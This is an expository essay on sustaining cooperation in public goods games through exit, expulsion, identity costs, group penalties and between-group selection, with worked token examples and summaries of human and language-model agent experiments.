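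Cooperators that walk away also have to find a better partner. *The opportunity cost of walking away in the spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) found that they did worse when the population was sparse or when agents defected by mistake. An agent that leaves then gives up more than it is likely to gain, and in some conditions it does better to forgive. Some friction is therefore useful against defectors as long as it doesn't trap cooperators, and in the five-agent game a fairly wide range of delays meets both conditions. A contributor with one defector in its group earns 24 tokens a round and loses 14 if it spends a round on its own. It makes up this loss within three rounds if it moves to a group where it earns 30, whereas the same wait reduces a roving defector's average to 22 a round.

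### Leaving a group is blunter than leaving a partner

Leaving a partner that defects removes exactly one agent from one's company. In a group of five, a contributor that leaves a defector also leaves three other contributors, and it makes them worse off:

| Contributors left with the defector | Each contributor gets | Defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 |
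| 1 | 15 | 25 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

Each departure gives the remaining contributors more reason to leave. It also reduces the defector's payoff without anyone giving up part of their own to punish the defector. After two departures, the defector earns no more than a contributor in a group without defectors.

In *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011), Aktipis applied Walk Away to a public goods game in which agents left any group that paid less than a threshold. In the running example, an agent with a threshold of 20 tokens stays with one defector but leaves if there are two, and an agent with a threshold of 30 leaves if there are any. She found that cooperators had the advantage when thresholds were high and agents therefore left more readily. High thresholds caused a lot of movement at first but much less later, after selection had made the groups more cooperative.

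Her result depends partly on what happens to those left behind. In the model of *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021), a group dissolves as soon as any member leaves, and everyone returns to the pool from which new groups form. So a single impatient agent can end a group that the others wanted to continue.

Defectors may also follow the contributors that leave. In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) let cooperativeness and mobility evolve together on a grid. Cooperation survived in their simulations, but cooperators kept moving away and defectors kept catching up.

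### When people can move

In a public goods experiment by Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser, *Mobility and Cooperation: On the Run* (1999), human participants could change groups between rounds. The more cooperative participants kept moving away from the less cooperative ones, who kept following them. In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, by contrast, people who moved to the successful group could expect punishment there if they kept free-riding.

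Efferson, Roca and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, made it harder for participants to follow one another. They placed 31 or 35 participants on a grid of 144 cells. In each of 100 rounds, participants could ask to move to a nearby empty cell, then played a public goods game with whoever occupied the adjacent cells. They could see which cells were occupied, but not who was in them or how those people had behaved. In a control condition, the computer randomly assigned other participants to the occupied cells on the same series of maps.

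People cooperated significantly more when they chose their own location. In the second half of the control sessions, cooperating reduced a participant's payoff by 28% of the endowment, but among those who could move, cooperators and defectors earned the same on average. Cooperators and defectors moved about equally often (32% and 30% of the time), but only cooperators tended to leave places where few others cooperated. Among those who had just cooperated and wanted to move, 78% chose to cooperate again if they moved, but only 48% if they had to stay.

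Moving cost nothing in this experiment, and there were only two sessions per condition. Moving also made cooperation at most as profitable as defection, so defectors had no reason to start cooperating. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* reports a similar balance among people who could leave a partner. They cooperated 56% of the time over 60 rounds, and cooperation and defection both persisted, as the Out-for-Tat model predicts.

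Mobility doesn't always increase cooperation. It didn't in the experiment of *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, where people could move only a short distance. The paper's main explanation is that nobody could leave one neighbour without also changing others. A contributor in a group of five has the same problem, and so did participants in the experiment by Efferson and colleagues. But those participants could choose among up to 80 surrounding cells, so they may have found it easier to leave a bad neighbourhood entirely.

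### Expelling members and admitting new ones

Contributors can also expel a defector instead of leaving the group themselves. If four contributors do this before they divide the pot, each gets 30 tokens instead of 24, and the defector keeps only its own 10. An agent that pays 1 token to expel the defector by itself ends with 29, which is 5 more than if nobody had acted, whereas a peer punisher ends the round with 23. Contributors that let another agent do the expelling get 1 token more than that agent, but each would rather expel the defector alone than let it stay.

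Expulsion is also easier to start than punishment. In a group with three defectors, two agents that contribute and expel end with 27 tokens each, even if each pays for all three removals, while the defectors are left with 10. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Tatsuya Sasaki and Satoshi Uchida (2013) found that agents that exclude free-riders from the benefits can spread from small numbers and resist second-order free-riders, even when exclusion is costly and sometimes fails.

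However, expulsion deters defection only to the extent that the agent would lose something by leaving. An agent that another group will soon accept loses little, so expelling it protects the group but passes the defector on to the next one.

A group can also expel the wrong agents, and the payoffs in the running example don't discourage this. Five contributors earn 30 tokens each, and if they expel one of the five for no reason, the remaining four still earn 30 each.

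The same arithmetic makes groups reluctant to admit anyone. Four contributors gain nothing from a fifth, but if the newcomer defects, the four lose a total of 24 tokens in the first round. If one newcomer in ten defects, an entry fee of 2.4 tokens would cover the expected loss. Groups have a stronger reason to let newcomers in when they run a service that works better with more users.

Closed groups make leaving harder for every agent, including contributors stuck among defectors. A group that knows nothing about a newcomer can't tell whether it left its last group to escape a fine or to get away from four defectors. Controlling entry therefore supports a norm only if groups can tell these two kinds of newcomer apart, or can make newcomers prove themselves in a way that contributors will accept and roving defectors will not.

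T. K. Ahn, R. Mark Isaac and Timothy Salmon (2008) compared entry and exit rules in *Endogenous Group Formation*. In one version of their public goods experiment, participants could change groups freely. In the other two, only joining or only leaving was restricted. The rules significantly affected what individuals did and how the groups performed. Experiments with fixed groups may therefore be a poor guide to settings where membership is open.

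### Agents that come back under a new name

An AI agent may lose nothing by leaving a group, whereas a person who leaves a community usually loses friends, a home or a job. The agent's operator can shut it down and start the same model under a new name, with the same instructions and a copy of its memory. If other agents know it only by its name, any fine or bad record stays with the old name, and the agent may even rejoin the group it has just left.

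Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) analysed this problem for people on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet at random in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and can return at any time as someone new. If a community treated newcomers well, defectors would keep coming back as newcomers, so members have to distrust strangers, and new players have to accept bad treatment at first. Friedman and Resnick show that no stable arrangement can do much better than this as long as players can change names freely. The trust-building phase has the same purpose as this initial bad treatment, and it reduced the average payoff in the earlier example from 15 tokens to 14 even though nobody was cheating.

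With an entry fee, an agent has to pay each time it joins under a new name. If the five-agent group charges 5 tokens, a defector that returns under a new name every round is left with 29 tokens each round. The fee barely lowers the average for a contributor that stays for 100 rounds, but one that needs the service for only two rounds averages 27.5 tokens per round. A refundable deposit is less of a burden, since an agent that leaves in good standing gets it back, and a defector can't avoid the fine by disappearing. But the group can only be sure of collecting a fine up to the size of the deposit, and someone trustworthy has to hold the deposit.

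Friedman and Resnick also suggest names that are free but impossible to replace. An intermediary would give each person one name for each community, without learning which person uses which name. A person could then escape a bad record only by leaving the community permanently.

Recent proposals for AI agents include some of the tools for this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers for individual agents and ways to tie an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the protocols that people already use to log in to websites, so that a service could check whom an agent acts for and what that person has authorised.

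Giving each running copy of an agent an identifier would not raise the exit cost if the operator could get another identifier for free. The record has to follow the operator, or at least something the operator can't cheaply replace. A determined operator may still register a new company or buy a good record from someone who no longer needs it. But the identifier only has to cost more to replace than an agent can gain by defecting under it before others find out. In the running example, any exit cost above 4 tokens is enough.

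### Learners that choose their partners

Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi (2020) used reinforcement learning to train selfish agents to choose partners and play the prisoner's dilemma with them. The agents learned to cooperate and to retaliate against defectors, much as tit-for-tat does. When the agents were paired at random instead, defection became dominant.

*Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (2024) argues that this kind of partner selection relies on restrictive assumptions, namely that an agent can choose any partner without that partner's consent and can see what everyone has done before. The paper instead studies agents that can leave a match. This setting requires less of the platform and is closer to the situation of an assistant that knows only how its own dealings have gone. The earlier design also excludes by assumption the problem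 of defectors returning under new names, since an agent that can see everyone's past can't mistake an old defector for a newcomer.

### Language models that move house or vote each other out

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), 225 agents could move freely between nine city blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's happiness score was highest when its block was exactly half full, and it fell more for empty space than for crowding. An agent that moved from a block of 20 to a block of 30 would therefore gain 0.08 points, while the other residents of the two blocks would lose a total of 1.36 points.

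This is a social dilemma about crowding. Agents make no contributions, and they can't be punished or refused entry to a block. Agents running on o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 86% of the best possible total. Those on Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models reached the best total every time, often through moves that left the mover worse off. A public message board raised o1-mini's result to 93% but hardly changed o3-mini's. Li and colleagues interpret the difference as an inherent tendency of the models. However, every agent was told to consider the collective result as well as its own, so the models may differ in how they weighed that instruction. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

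In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents had a limited number of rounds to vote out members until they reached a target size. The agents in each group came from three to five families of open-weight models. Expelling a member required about two thirds of the votes. Each round, an agent could send its vote and a short message to two others.

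In their game, the whole group succeeded or failed together, nobody had defected, and no agent lost anything by being removed, so it isn't a social dilemma. It shows how language models choose whom to expel when they have no reason based on conduct to choose anyone. When the agents could see each agent's model family, they voted in blocs along family lines. When they saw no labels, no blocs formed. Blocs still formed when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours, so the agents were following the label they saw and not the model behind it.

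The labels also made it harder to reach a decision. With 12 agents, groups that could see the true labels succeeded 61% as often as groups without labels. With 25 agents, no group with family labels finished in time, though only 8 of 100 groups without labels did.

In Rehm's fishery, where removal could mean starvation, agents almost never voted to expel a named member. Agents may be far less willing to vote someone out when expulsion has consequences, so the blocs in a game without stakes don't show that models would expel contributors from a working group. The blocs do suggest that once a group has decided to expel someone, an arbitrary label can influence whom it picks.

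An identifier supports a norm by carrying an agent's record from one group to the next, but if it also reveals the agent's developer, other agents may vote based on the developer instead of the record. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that the system's operator keep this information but hide it from the agents. A platform that controls entry could do the same by checking a newcomer's record itself and showing members only a neutral name and what the agent has done.

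## Penalties that fall on the whole group

Fines, expulsion and bad records all depend on somebody knowing which agent defected, but often only the overall result is visible. The operator of an online service may see that the total load is too high without knowing which assistants caused it, and respond by slowing the service for all of them. This is a group penalty, which falls on every member because of what some of them did. People use such penalties too. Schild, in *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*, gives the example of a football authority that bans all of a team's supporters from the next match because a handful lit flares or stormed the pitch. Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, mention credit unions, where fees rise for every member when a few default on their loans.

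### Why the group has to lose something

Economists studied the problem in teams where outsiders can measure what the team produces but can't tell who worked. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that such a team needs somebody outside it who can withhold part of the output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in a few pages. The same reasoning applies to the five-agent game.

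When all five contribute, the pot pays out 150 tokens, or 30 each. If one defects, it pays out 120. The defector keeps its 10 tokens, so its share of the pot must be 20 or less to deter it. Nobody knows who defected, so the same limit has to apply to all five agents, who can receive at most 100 in total. The other 20 tokens have to leave the group. No rule that always shares out the whole pot can deter all five agents from defecting.

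The members can't easily impose this loss on themselves, because once someone has defected they would all rather share the 20 tokens than throw them away. An outsider can enforce the loss, but one that keeps the tokens may be tempted to provoke a defection. For example, an operator that keeps a penalty of 6 tokens from each agent collects 30 whenever anyone defects. It could pay one agent 3 tokens to defect, leaving that agent with 31 instead of 30, and still make a profit of 27. The penalty is safer if the tokens go to someone who has no influence over the group.

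Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found a partial exception for agents that dislike risk. His "massacre" contract punishes all members but one when output is low. In the five-agent game, the operator might respond to low output by giving the whole pot to one agent chosen at random. A lone defector would still average 34 tokens, but four times out of five it would get only 10. A sufficiently cautious agent would prefer the certain 30 from cooperating, and the operator would not have to take any tokens out of the group.

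### Two stable outcomes

Suppose the operator takes 6 tokens from each of the five agents if anyone defects:

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | – |
| 4 | 18 | 28 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | – | 4 |

A lone defector ends with 28 tokens instead of 30, so full compliance is stable. But once one agent has defected, the penalty applies whatever the others do. A second defector gets 22 tokens instead of the 18 it would get by contributing, the same gain of 4 tokens as in a game without penalties. General defection is therefore also stable, and it leaves each agent with 4 tokens instead of the 10 it would have had if the operator had imposed no penalty.

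Which outcome a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other. An agent's contribution averts the penalty only if the other four all contribute. If each of them does so with probability q, contributing is worthwhile when

6 × q⁴ > 4

This requires q to be above 90%. The same threshold applies to a large population of imitators in randomly formed groups, where contribution spreads if more than 90% already contribute and declines otherwise. Doubling the penalty to 12 lowers the threshold to 76%, but if all agents then defect, each ends up with a loss of 2 tokens.

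A group penalty also leaves the order of payoffs inside the group unchanged. The lone defector still earns 10 tokens more than its neighbours, so an agent that copies the top earner in its own group will copy the defector. Imitation favours contributors only if agents can also see groups that avoided the penalty. With one defector in a population of N agents, the contributors average 30 − 48/(N − 1) tokens, which exceeds the defector's 28 when N is greater than 25.

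### Charging for the size of the shortfall

The second stable outcome arises because the penalty is all or nothing. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985; journal version 1988) proposed a more gradual scheme for farm pollution. A regulator can measure the pollution in a river but can't trace it to individual farms, and the weather also affects the reading. Each farm therefore pays a charge for every unit of measured pollution above a target and receives a rebate for every unit below it. The regulator can add a fixed penalty for missing the target, or use the fixed penalty alone.

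Segerson's scheme charges each farm for the whole river's pollution. If the farms split the bill for the damage, each would pay for only part of the damage it added, and free-riding would return. Segerson borrowed the solution from Holmstrom, which is to let total payments differ from the total damage so that each farm can pay for all the damage it adds.

In the five-agent game, the operator could charge each member 0.5 tokens for every token missing from a full pot of 50. An agent that keeps its 10 tokens then gains 4 from the game but pays 5 in charges, whatever the other agents do, so general defection is no longer stable. With one defector, for example, a contributor ends with 19 tokens and would have only 18 if it defected too. Any charge above 0.4 has this effect. The disadvantage is that each defection that still occurs takes 25 tokens in charges from the group.

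Random weather makes even Segerson's fixed penalty partly gradual, because cleaner farming always reduces the probability of missing the target. Every farm therefore has some reason to do a little more. The five-agent game has no randomness, so an agent's contribution either decides whether the group is penalized or makes no difference. Segerson and Wu (2006) later studied charges held in reserve as a threat, and found that whether the best outcome is the only equilibrium depends on how the charge is designed and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively.

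To run the scheme, the regulator has to know how much each farm's efforts affect the river, which may require a model of the whole watershed. Rebates can cost far more than the improvement is worth, since every farm gets credit for all of it. A fixed penalty alone gives no extra reward to farms that do more than their share.

### Policing each other or hiding the defection

Members of a group usually know more about each other than the authority does. *Collective sanctions* (Levinson, 2003) analyses group penalties as a way to use this knowledge by having the group identify and control its own wrongdoers. In the five-agent game, a contributor that stops a lone defector gains 6 tokens without a group penalty and 12 with one, so the penalty doubles its incentive to bear the cost of policing.

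But the penalty also gives contributors and defectors a common interest in deceiving or resisting the operator. In a 1988 analysis of criminal penalties on groups, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn argued that such a penalty is stable only if members prefer compliance to the best alternative, which may be passivity or revolt. He also argued that the best response depends on the group's size and cohesion.

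Suppose a contributor would have to spend 8 tokens to stop a defector, or 1 token to help hide the defection. It ends with 22 tokens if it stops the defector, 23 if it helps hide the defection, and 18 if it does nothing, so it helps the defector. A heavier penalty wouldn't change this, because stopping the defector and hiding the defection both avoid the penalty. The operator would have to raise the number of tokens it takes to hide a defection or lower the number it takes to stop one.

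*Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* reports computational experiments in which incentives to work for the collective good could lead a group to enforce norms that opposed that good. Cohesion can then make matters worse, because members of a cohesive group enforce the harmful norm effectively. Levinson also considers the danger that groups control their members too strictly.

An authority may be able to get some of the benefits of mutual monitoring with a less severe rule. Marx and Squintani show that in some settings a manager can obtain high effort by assigning team members to monitor each other, without penalising members who fail to monitor as long as the team's output is high. They note that law, company policy or union agreements may rule out joint penalties.

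### Errors, large groups and exit

So far the operator has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it detects a real defection with probability d and wrongly reports one with probability f when everyone has contributed. With a penalty of F tokens, an agent that expects the others to comply will also comply if

F × (d − f) > 4

If the operator catches every defection but raises a false alarm in 10% of rounds, a penalty of 6 is still enough, and compliant agents average 29.4 tokens. If it catches only half of all defections, the penalty has to exceed 10. False alarms do much more damage if agents respond to a penalty by defecting, because a single one can then move the group from one stable outcome to the other.

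Agents' mistakes matter more as the group grows. Suppose each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, and the gain from defecting stays at 4 tokens whatever the group's size. In a group of five, the other four all contribute in 96% of rounds, so an agent that defects can expect to lose 5.8 tokens to the penalty. In a group of 100, at least one other agent usually defects by accident, so the penalty usually applies anyway and the expected loss from defecting falls to 2.2 tokens. A penalty of 6 tokens no longer deters defection in groups of more than 41. In the group of 100, the penalty would have to exceed 10.8 tokens, and every member would pay it in 63% of rounds even though all of them meant to comply.

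A charge proportional to the shortfall avoids this because each missing token makes the same difference in any group. The operator can also set the target slightly below the full pot, so that the charges and rebates for ordinary mistakes cancel out.

Exit weakens a group penalty in two ways. A contributor with a defector in its group gets 24 tokens without the penalty and 18 with it, so if it could get 20 by staying out of the game, the penalty would drive it away. The defector may also leave before the operator takes the penalty, as it can with any fine, and then only the four contributors pay. A deposit of 6 tokens from each agent would prevent this. Segerson recognised a similar limit for her farmers, who could refuse the charge only by giving up farming.

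### Experiments with people

Laboratory results are mixed, partly because some experiments used penalties too small to deter a self-interested player. In *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021), 108 people played a public goods game in groups of three for 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens and got back half a token for every token contributed. In a third of rounds, a computer checked whether anyone had contributed 10 tokens or fewer. Under individual penalties, each person who had done so lost 7 tokens. Under group penalties, all three members lost 7 if any of them had done so.

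| | Individual penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Without peer punishment | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| With peer punishment | 11.35 | 10.03 |

The figures are average contributions out of 20. Group penalties alone made no difference to contributions. When people could also punish each other, contributions were lower with group penalties than without, although this was the setting expected to favour them. Most participants also considered the group penalty unfair.

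However, contributing nothing carried an expected fine of only 2.3 tokens, while contributing the required 11 tokens reduced a player's payoff by 5.5. Neither kind of penalty should have deterred a selfish player, so the experiment mainly tested moral reactions and peer pressure. The evidence that group penalties did harm is also weaker than the comparison suggests, because each condition had only about ten groups and the difference between the regimes was not significant in a regression that accounted for repeated decisions by the same people and had no other controls.

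Chapkovski also describes an unpublished 2007 experiment by Eric Dickson, in which one member of each five-person group could punish all the others collectively. Group punishment raised cooperation slightly and briefly when that member earned more from a successful project, but reduced it when the member's interests were opposed to the group's.

An experiment by Fatas and colleagues had a more favourable result. If a group's average contribution was too low, one randomly chosen member lost their share of the public good. People considered this unfair too, but cooperation rose significantly. Chapkovski points out that each additional violator raised the probability of exclusion, so the penalty resembled Segerson's gradual charge.

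Group punishment also seems to work better when members consent to it. In a public goods experiment by Duell and colleagues, members saw the group's total contribution exactly but had only unreliable information about what each person gave. In one condition, they could commit to a punishment of the whole group if the total missed a target. Contributions and overall payoffs were higher in this condition than with no punishment or with ordinary peer punishment. Neither commitment to individual punishment nor group punishment without commitment did as well.

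Because there are two stable outcomes, agreeing to a group penalty may help by showing members that the others expect to meet the target, which makes contributing less risky. But people may also be more willing to accept the penalty when they already intend to contribute, and contributions in groups that did not commit were no higher than without any punishment. The experiment shows that giving people the option helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from the penalty itself.

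*Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations with more favourable results, but in an easier game. In this snowdrift game, a single cooperator is enough to provide a benefit b to everyone in a group of N, and the cooperators split the cost c. The penalty falls on every member and depends on how many cooperate. Full cooperation becomes stable when the penalty's intensity exceeds 2c/N, whereas a group reward needs an intensity above (N − 1)c. With five members and a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.4 for the penalty and 4 for the reward.

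General defection was unstable in the single-population version, but in this game, unlike in a public goods game, a lone cooperator benefits from acting even without a penalty. The starting point still mattered, since populations with few cooperators could settle into a mixture of cooperators and defectors instead of reaching full cooperation. In a second version, where members of one species could punish a group of another, both general defection and full cooperation could be stable, as in the five-agent game.

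### Language models facing a shared loss

In the collective-risk game, the group penalty is a natural catastrophe. If the group misses its target, all members risk losing their savings, however much each contributed. When the risk is high, the game has the same two kinds of stable outcome as the five-agent game with a penalty. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 of these games to test whether language models respond to the size of such a penalty and to each other's behaviour.

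In groups of copies of one model, most models contributed about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, whatever the risk. This was wasteful when the risk was low. At a 10% risk, an agent would keep an average of 36 units if nobody contributed, but only 20 if everyone contributed an equal share. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that contributed nothing when there was no risk.

The first two columns of figures below come from games with the standard prompt across all levels of risk. The other columns show average contributions when the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff mattered.

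| Model | Groups reaching the target | Average payoff | Contribution at 0% risk | At 10% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed differently at zero risk than at 10%, but about the same at 10% and 90%. An extremely cautious agent might behave like this, because any risk could leave it with nothing, but caution can't explain contributions at zero risk.

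Groups failed in two ways that the success rates don't show. Grok 4.20's groups always reached the target but kept contributing after they had reached it. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups missed a target they would have reached by repeating their previous contributions. When the researchers removed two phrases from the prompt that hinted at an equal split, Qwen3-235B contributed much more and reached the target, but contributed more than necessary.

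Huynh and colleagues tested how the models respond to partners by placing one model among five scripted players. When the scripted players always contributed nothing, the group couldn't reach the target, and when they always contributed 4 units, it reached the target without the model's help. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did this consistently. The models played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, and in all 186 the best play was to contribute an equal share.

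They did adjust to their partners in simpler ways. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions across games with fixed-amount partners. Risk explained at most 5%, even when combined with its interaction with partner type, but it would have explained half of the variation for an agent that always played the best response. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing once the outcome was certain. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 wasted between 8 and 16 units per game after that point. The prompt listed past contributions but not the running total, so some of this waste may have come from poor arithmetic.

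Mixed groups failed easily. Five Gemini agents contributed exactly their share of the target, which left no room for a sixth player's mistake. When the sixth player was Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When a group needed one more round of equal contributions, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92% of cases. A shortfall of 2 units could then expose all six players to the full catastrophe. Huynh and colleagues calculated that if Qwen3-235B had contributed 2 units instead of zero in the last round, and everyone else's moves had stayed the same, 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups that included it would have succeeded.

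Groups that contributed more than they needed to could absorb such a shortfall. One Grok 4.20 agent was enough for a group with five Qwen3-235B agents to succeed in most games. But other models contributed less when their partners contributed a lot. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution fell to 10.5 units when the other five agents were Grok 4.20.

Players in one group share the same outcome, so those that contribute less expect to earn more than the others whether or not the group reaches its target, unless the catastrophe is certain to leave everyone with nothing. This left the lone defector 10 tokens ahead, and it also explains why imitation favoured Qwen3-235B in a population of six. In the population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents did better at moderate and high risk because they often met each other and kept their 20 units. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won in both populations, although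 its groups earned far less than they could have.

A larger population is not necessarily safer, because group size also matters. When Willis and colleagues had hundreds of agents play in groups of 64, selfish strategies took over.

Selection might also favour agents that find out how large the risk is. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) models agents that give up some of their payoff to observe the risk, then contribute or defect according to how much risk they tolerate. These agents do well in the model if they give up little to observe the risk and their tolerance is moderate. Populations of them cooperate more if both the payoff given up and the tolerance are fairly low. The language models in the experiment gave up nothing to learn the risk, because the prompt stated it, but most of them made little use of it.

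## Selection between groups, and what migration does to it

A group with more cooperators earns more, whether or not anyone penalises the groups that fall short. If people copy successful groups more often than failing ones, that alone may spread a cooperation norm. This is called between-group selection: a behaviour spreads because groups that have it survive longer, grow faster or attract more imitators. Selection within each group favours defection, because unpunished defectors earn more than cooperators. The outcome depends on whether selection is stronger between groups or within them.

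### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Suppose two groups play the five-agent game:

| Group | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cooperators, 1 defector | 24 | 34 | 26 |
| 1 cooperator, 4 defectors | 6 | 16 | 14 |

Defectors finish 10 tokens ahead of cooperators in both groups. But four of the five cooperators are in the rich group and four of the five defectors are in the poor one, so cooperators average 20.4 tokens overall and defectors 19.6. If every agent leaves copies in proportion to its payoff, cooperators increase from 50% to 51% of the population. This is Simpson's paradox, which also brought cooperators back in the optional game.

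The result requires the rich group to grow. If both groups stay at five members and agents copy only within their own group, cooperators drop from 80% to 74% of the rich group and from 20% to 9% of the poor one. They then make up 41% of the population.

George Price, who with Maynard Smith had brought evolution into game theory, also devised an equation that separates the two effects. In its two-level form, and assuming that agents copy strategies without error, it is

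w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(w_g, p_g) + E[Cov_g(w_i, p_i)]

Here w̄ is the average payoff in the population and Δp̄ is the change in the share of cooperators. Group g has average payoff w_g and share of cooperators p_g. Agent i has payoff w_i, and p_i is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. A covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so the first term on the right is positive if groups with more cooperators earn more. The second term is an average over all groups, weighted by size, of the covariance within each group, and it is negative if cooperators earn less than defectors in their own group.

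In the example, the groups' average payoffs lie 6 tokens above and below the overall average of 20, and their shares of cooperators lie 0.3 above and below 0.5, so the first term is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Within each group, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−10) = −1.6. Dividing the sum of the two, 0.2, by the overall average payoff of 20 gives 0.01, the increase of one percentage point.

If one defector moves from the poor group to the rich one, six agents share the rich group's pot, so its cooperators get 20 tokens each and its defectors 30. In the poor group, which now has four agents, the one cooperator gets 7.5 and each defector 17.5. Across both groups, cooperators average 17.5 tokens and defectors 22.5. The first term drops to 0.83, the second becomes more negative, at −2.08, and cooperators decline to 44% of the population. The defector that moved gets 30 tokens instead of 16.

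The equation breaks a change into terms but doesn't identify what caused it. If skilled agents earned 10 tokens more for themselves and did nothing for anyone else, groups with more skilled agents would still have higher average earnings, and the first term would still be positive. Richerson and colleagues (2003) nevertheless follow Price in using "group selection" for selection on heritable differences at any level above the individual, including differences that people pass on through culture.

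*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier, 2013) applies the equation to real populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to help explain how they swarm. The researchers varied how strongly the cells expressed a cooperative trait that lets the population expand. The benefit of expansion could outweigh the loss to the cooperating cells. But cells that cooperated all the time did well only when they were mostly among relatives, because cooperating greatly reduced their fitness and further cooperation brought diminishing returns. Cells that regulated their cooperation did well under a wider range of conditions.

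### How much cooperators have to cluster

The outcome in the two groups follows from their assortment, or how strongly cooperators cluster. Counting the agent itself, the average cooperator is in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in one with 32%. The difference, F, is 0.36. An agent's share of the pot is 30 tokens times the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator gives up 10 tokens to contribute. Cooperators are therefore ahead of defectors by an average of

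30F − 10

tokens. This is 0.8 for the original groups. After the defector moves, F is only one sixth and cooperators are 5 tokens behind. They gain ground only if F is greater than one third, or 1/r for a multiplier of r.

If groups of five form at random in a large population, F is 0.2, because a cooperator's group and a defector's group differ on average only by the agent itself. Cooperators then earn 4 tokens less than defectors, which is also what a lone defector gains. Unless the multiplier exceeds the group size, cooperators can do better than defectors only if the groups differ more than they would by chance.

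Selection also reduces the differences between groups. Suppose the two original groups keep growing in proportion to their payoffs, without splitting or exchanging members, and each continues to share one pot. The share of cooperators in the population rises from 50% to 51% and then 53%, but falls to 51% in the third round and 43% in the fourth. By then the poor group makes up only 5% of the population, so the rich group's faster growth can do little to raise the overall share of cooperators, and most of the rich group's own members are defectors. For cooperation to last, something has to keep producing groups with unusually many cooperators.

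### Groups that grow and split

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models how selection between groups can favor cooperation. Agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their copies join the same group. When a group reaches its maximum size, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and another random group dies to make room. Groups of cooperators earn higher payoffs, so they grow and split faster and displace groups of defectors.

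Each cooperator gives up c and provides a total benefit of b, which the other members of its group share. If the maximum group size is n and there are m groups, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m

"Favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the whole population than a mutant whose strategy makes no difference to payoffs. The formula assumes weak selection, very rare splits and no migration, with n and m both large. With more than two groups, the exact condition has m − 2 in place of m.

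In the running example, contributing reduces an agent's own payoff by 4 tokens and gives the other four members a total of 24, so b/c is 6. With ten groups of at most five agents, the threshold for b/c is 1.5, or about 1.6 by the exact condition, so selection favours cooperation. With ten groups of at most 100 agents, the threshold rises to 11. If the multiplier stays at 3, b/c falls to about 3.1, because an agent in a large group gets back hardly any of its own contribution. Selection then favours defection unless there are at least 51 groups of that size.

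For cooperation to spread to the whole population in this model, a lone cooperator must take over its own group, and that group must then displace all the others. Suppose there are ten groups of five and each token raises an agent's rate of reproduction by 0.1%. The first step succeeds with probability 19.6%, slightly below the 20% expected by chance, and the second with probability 10.9%, slightly above the 10% expected. Cooperation therefore takes over the population with probability 2.14%, compared with 2% for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage.

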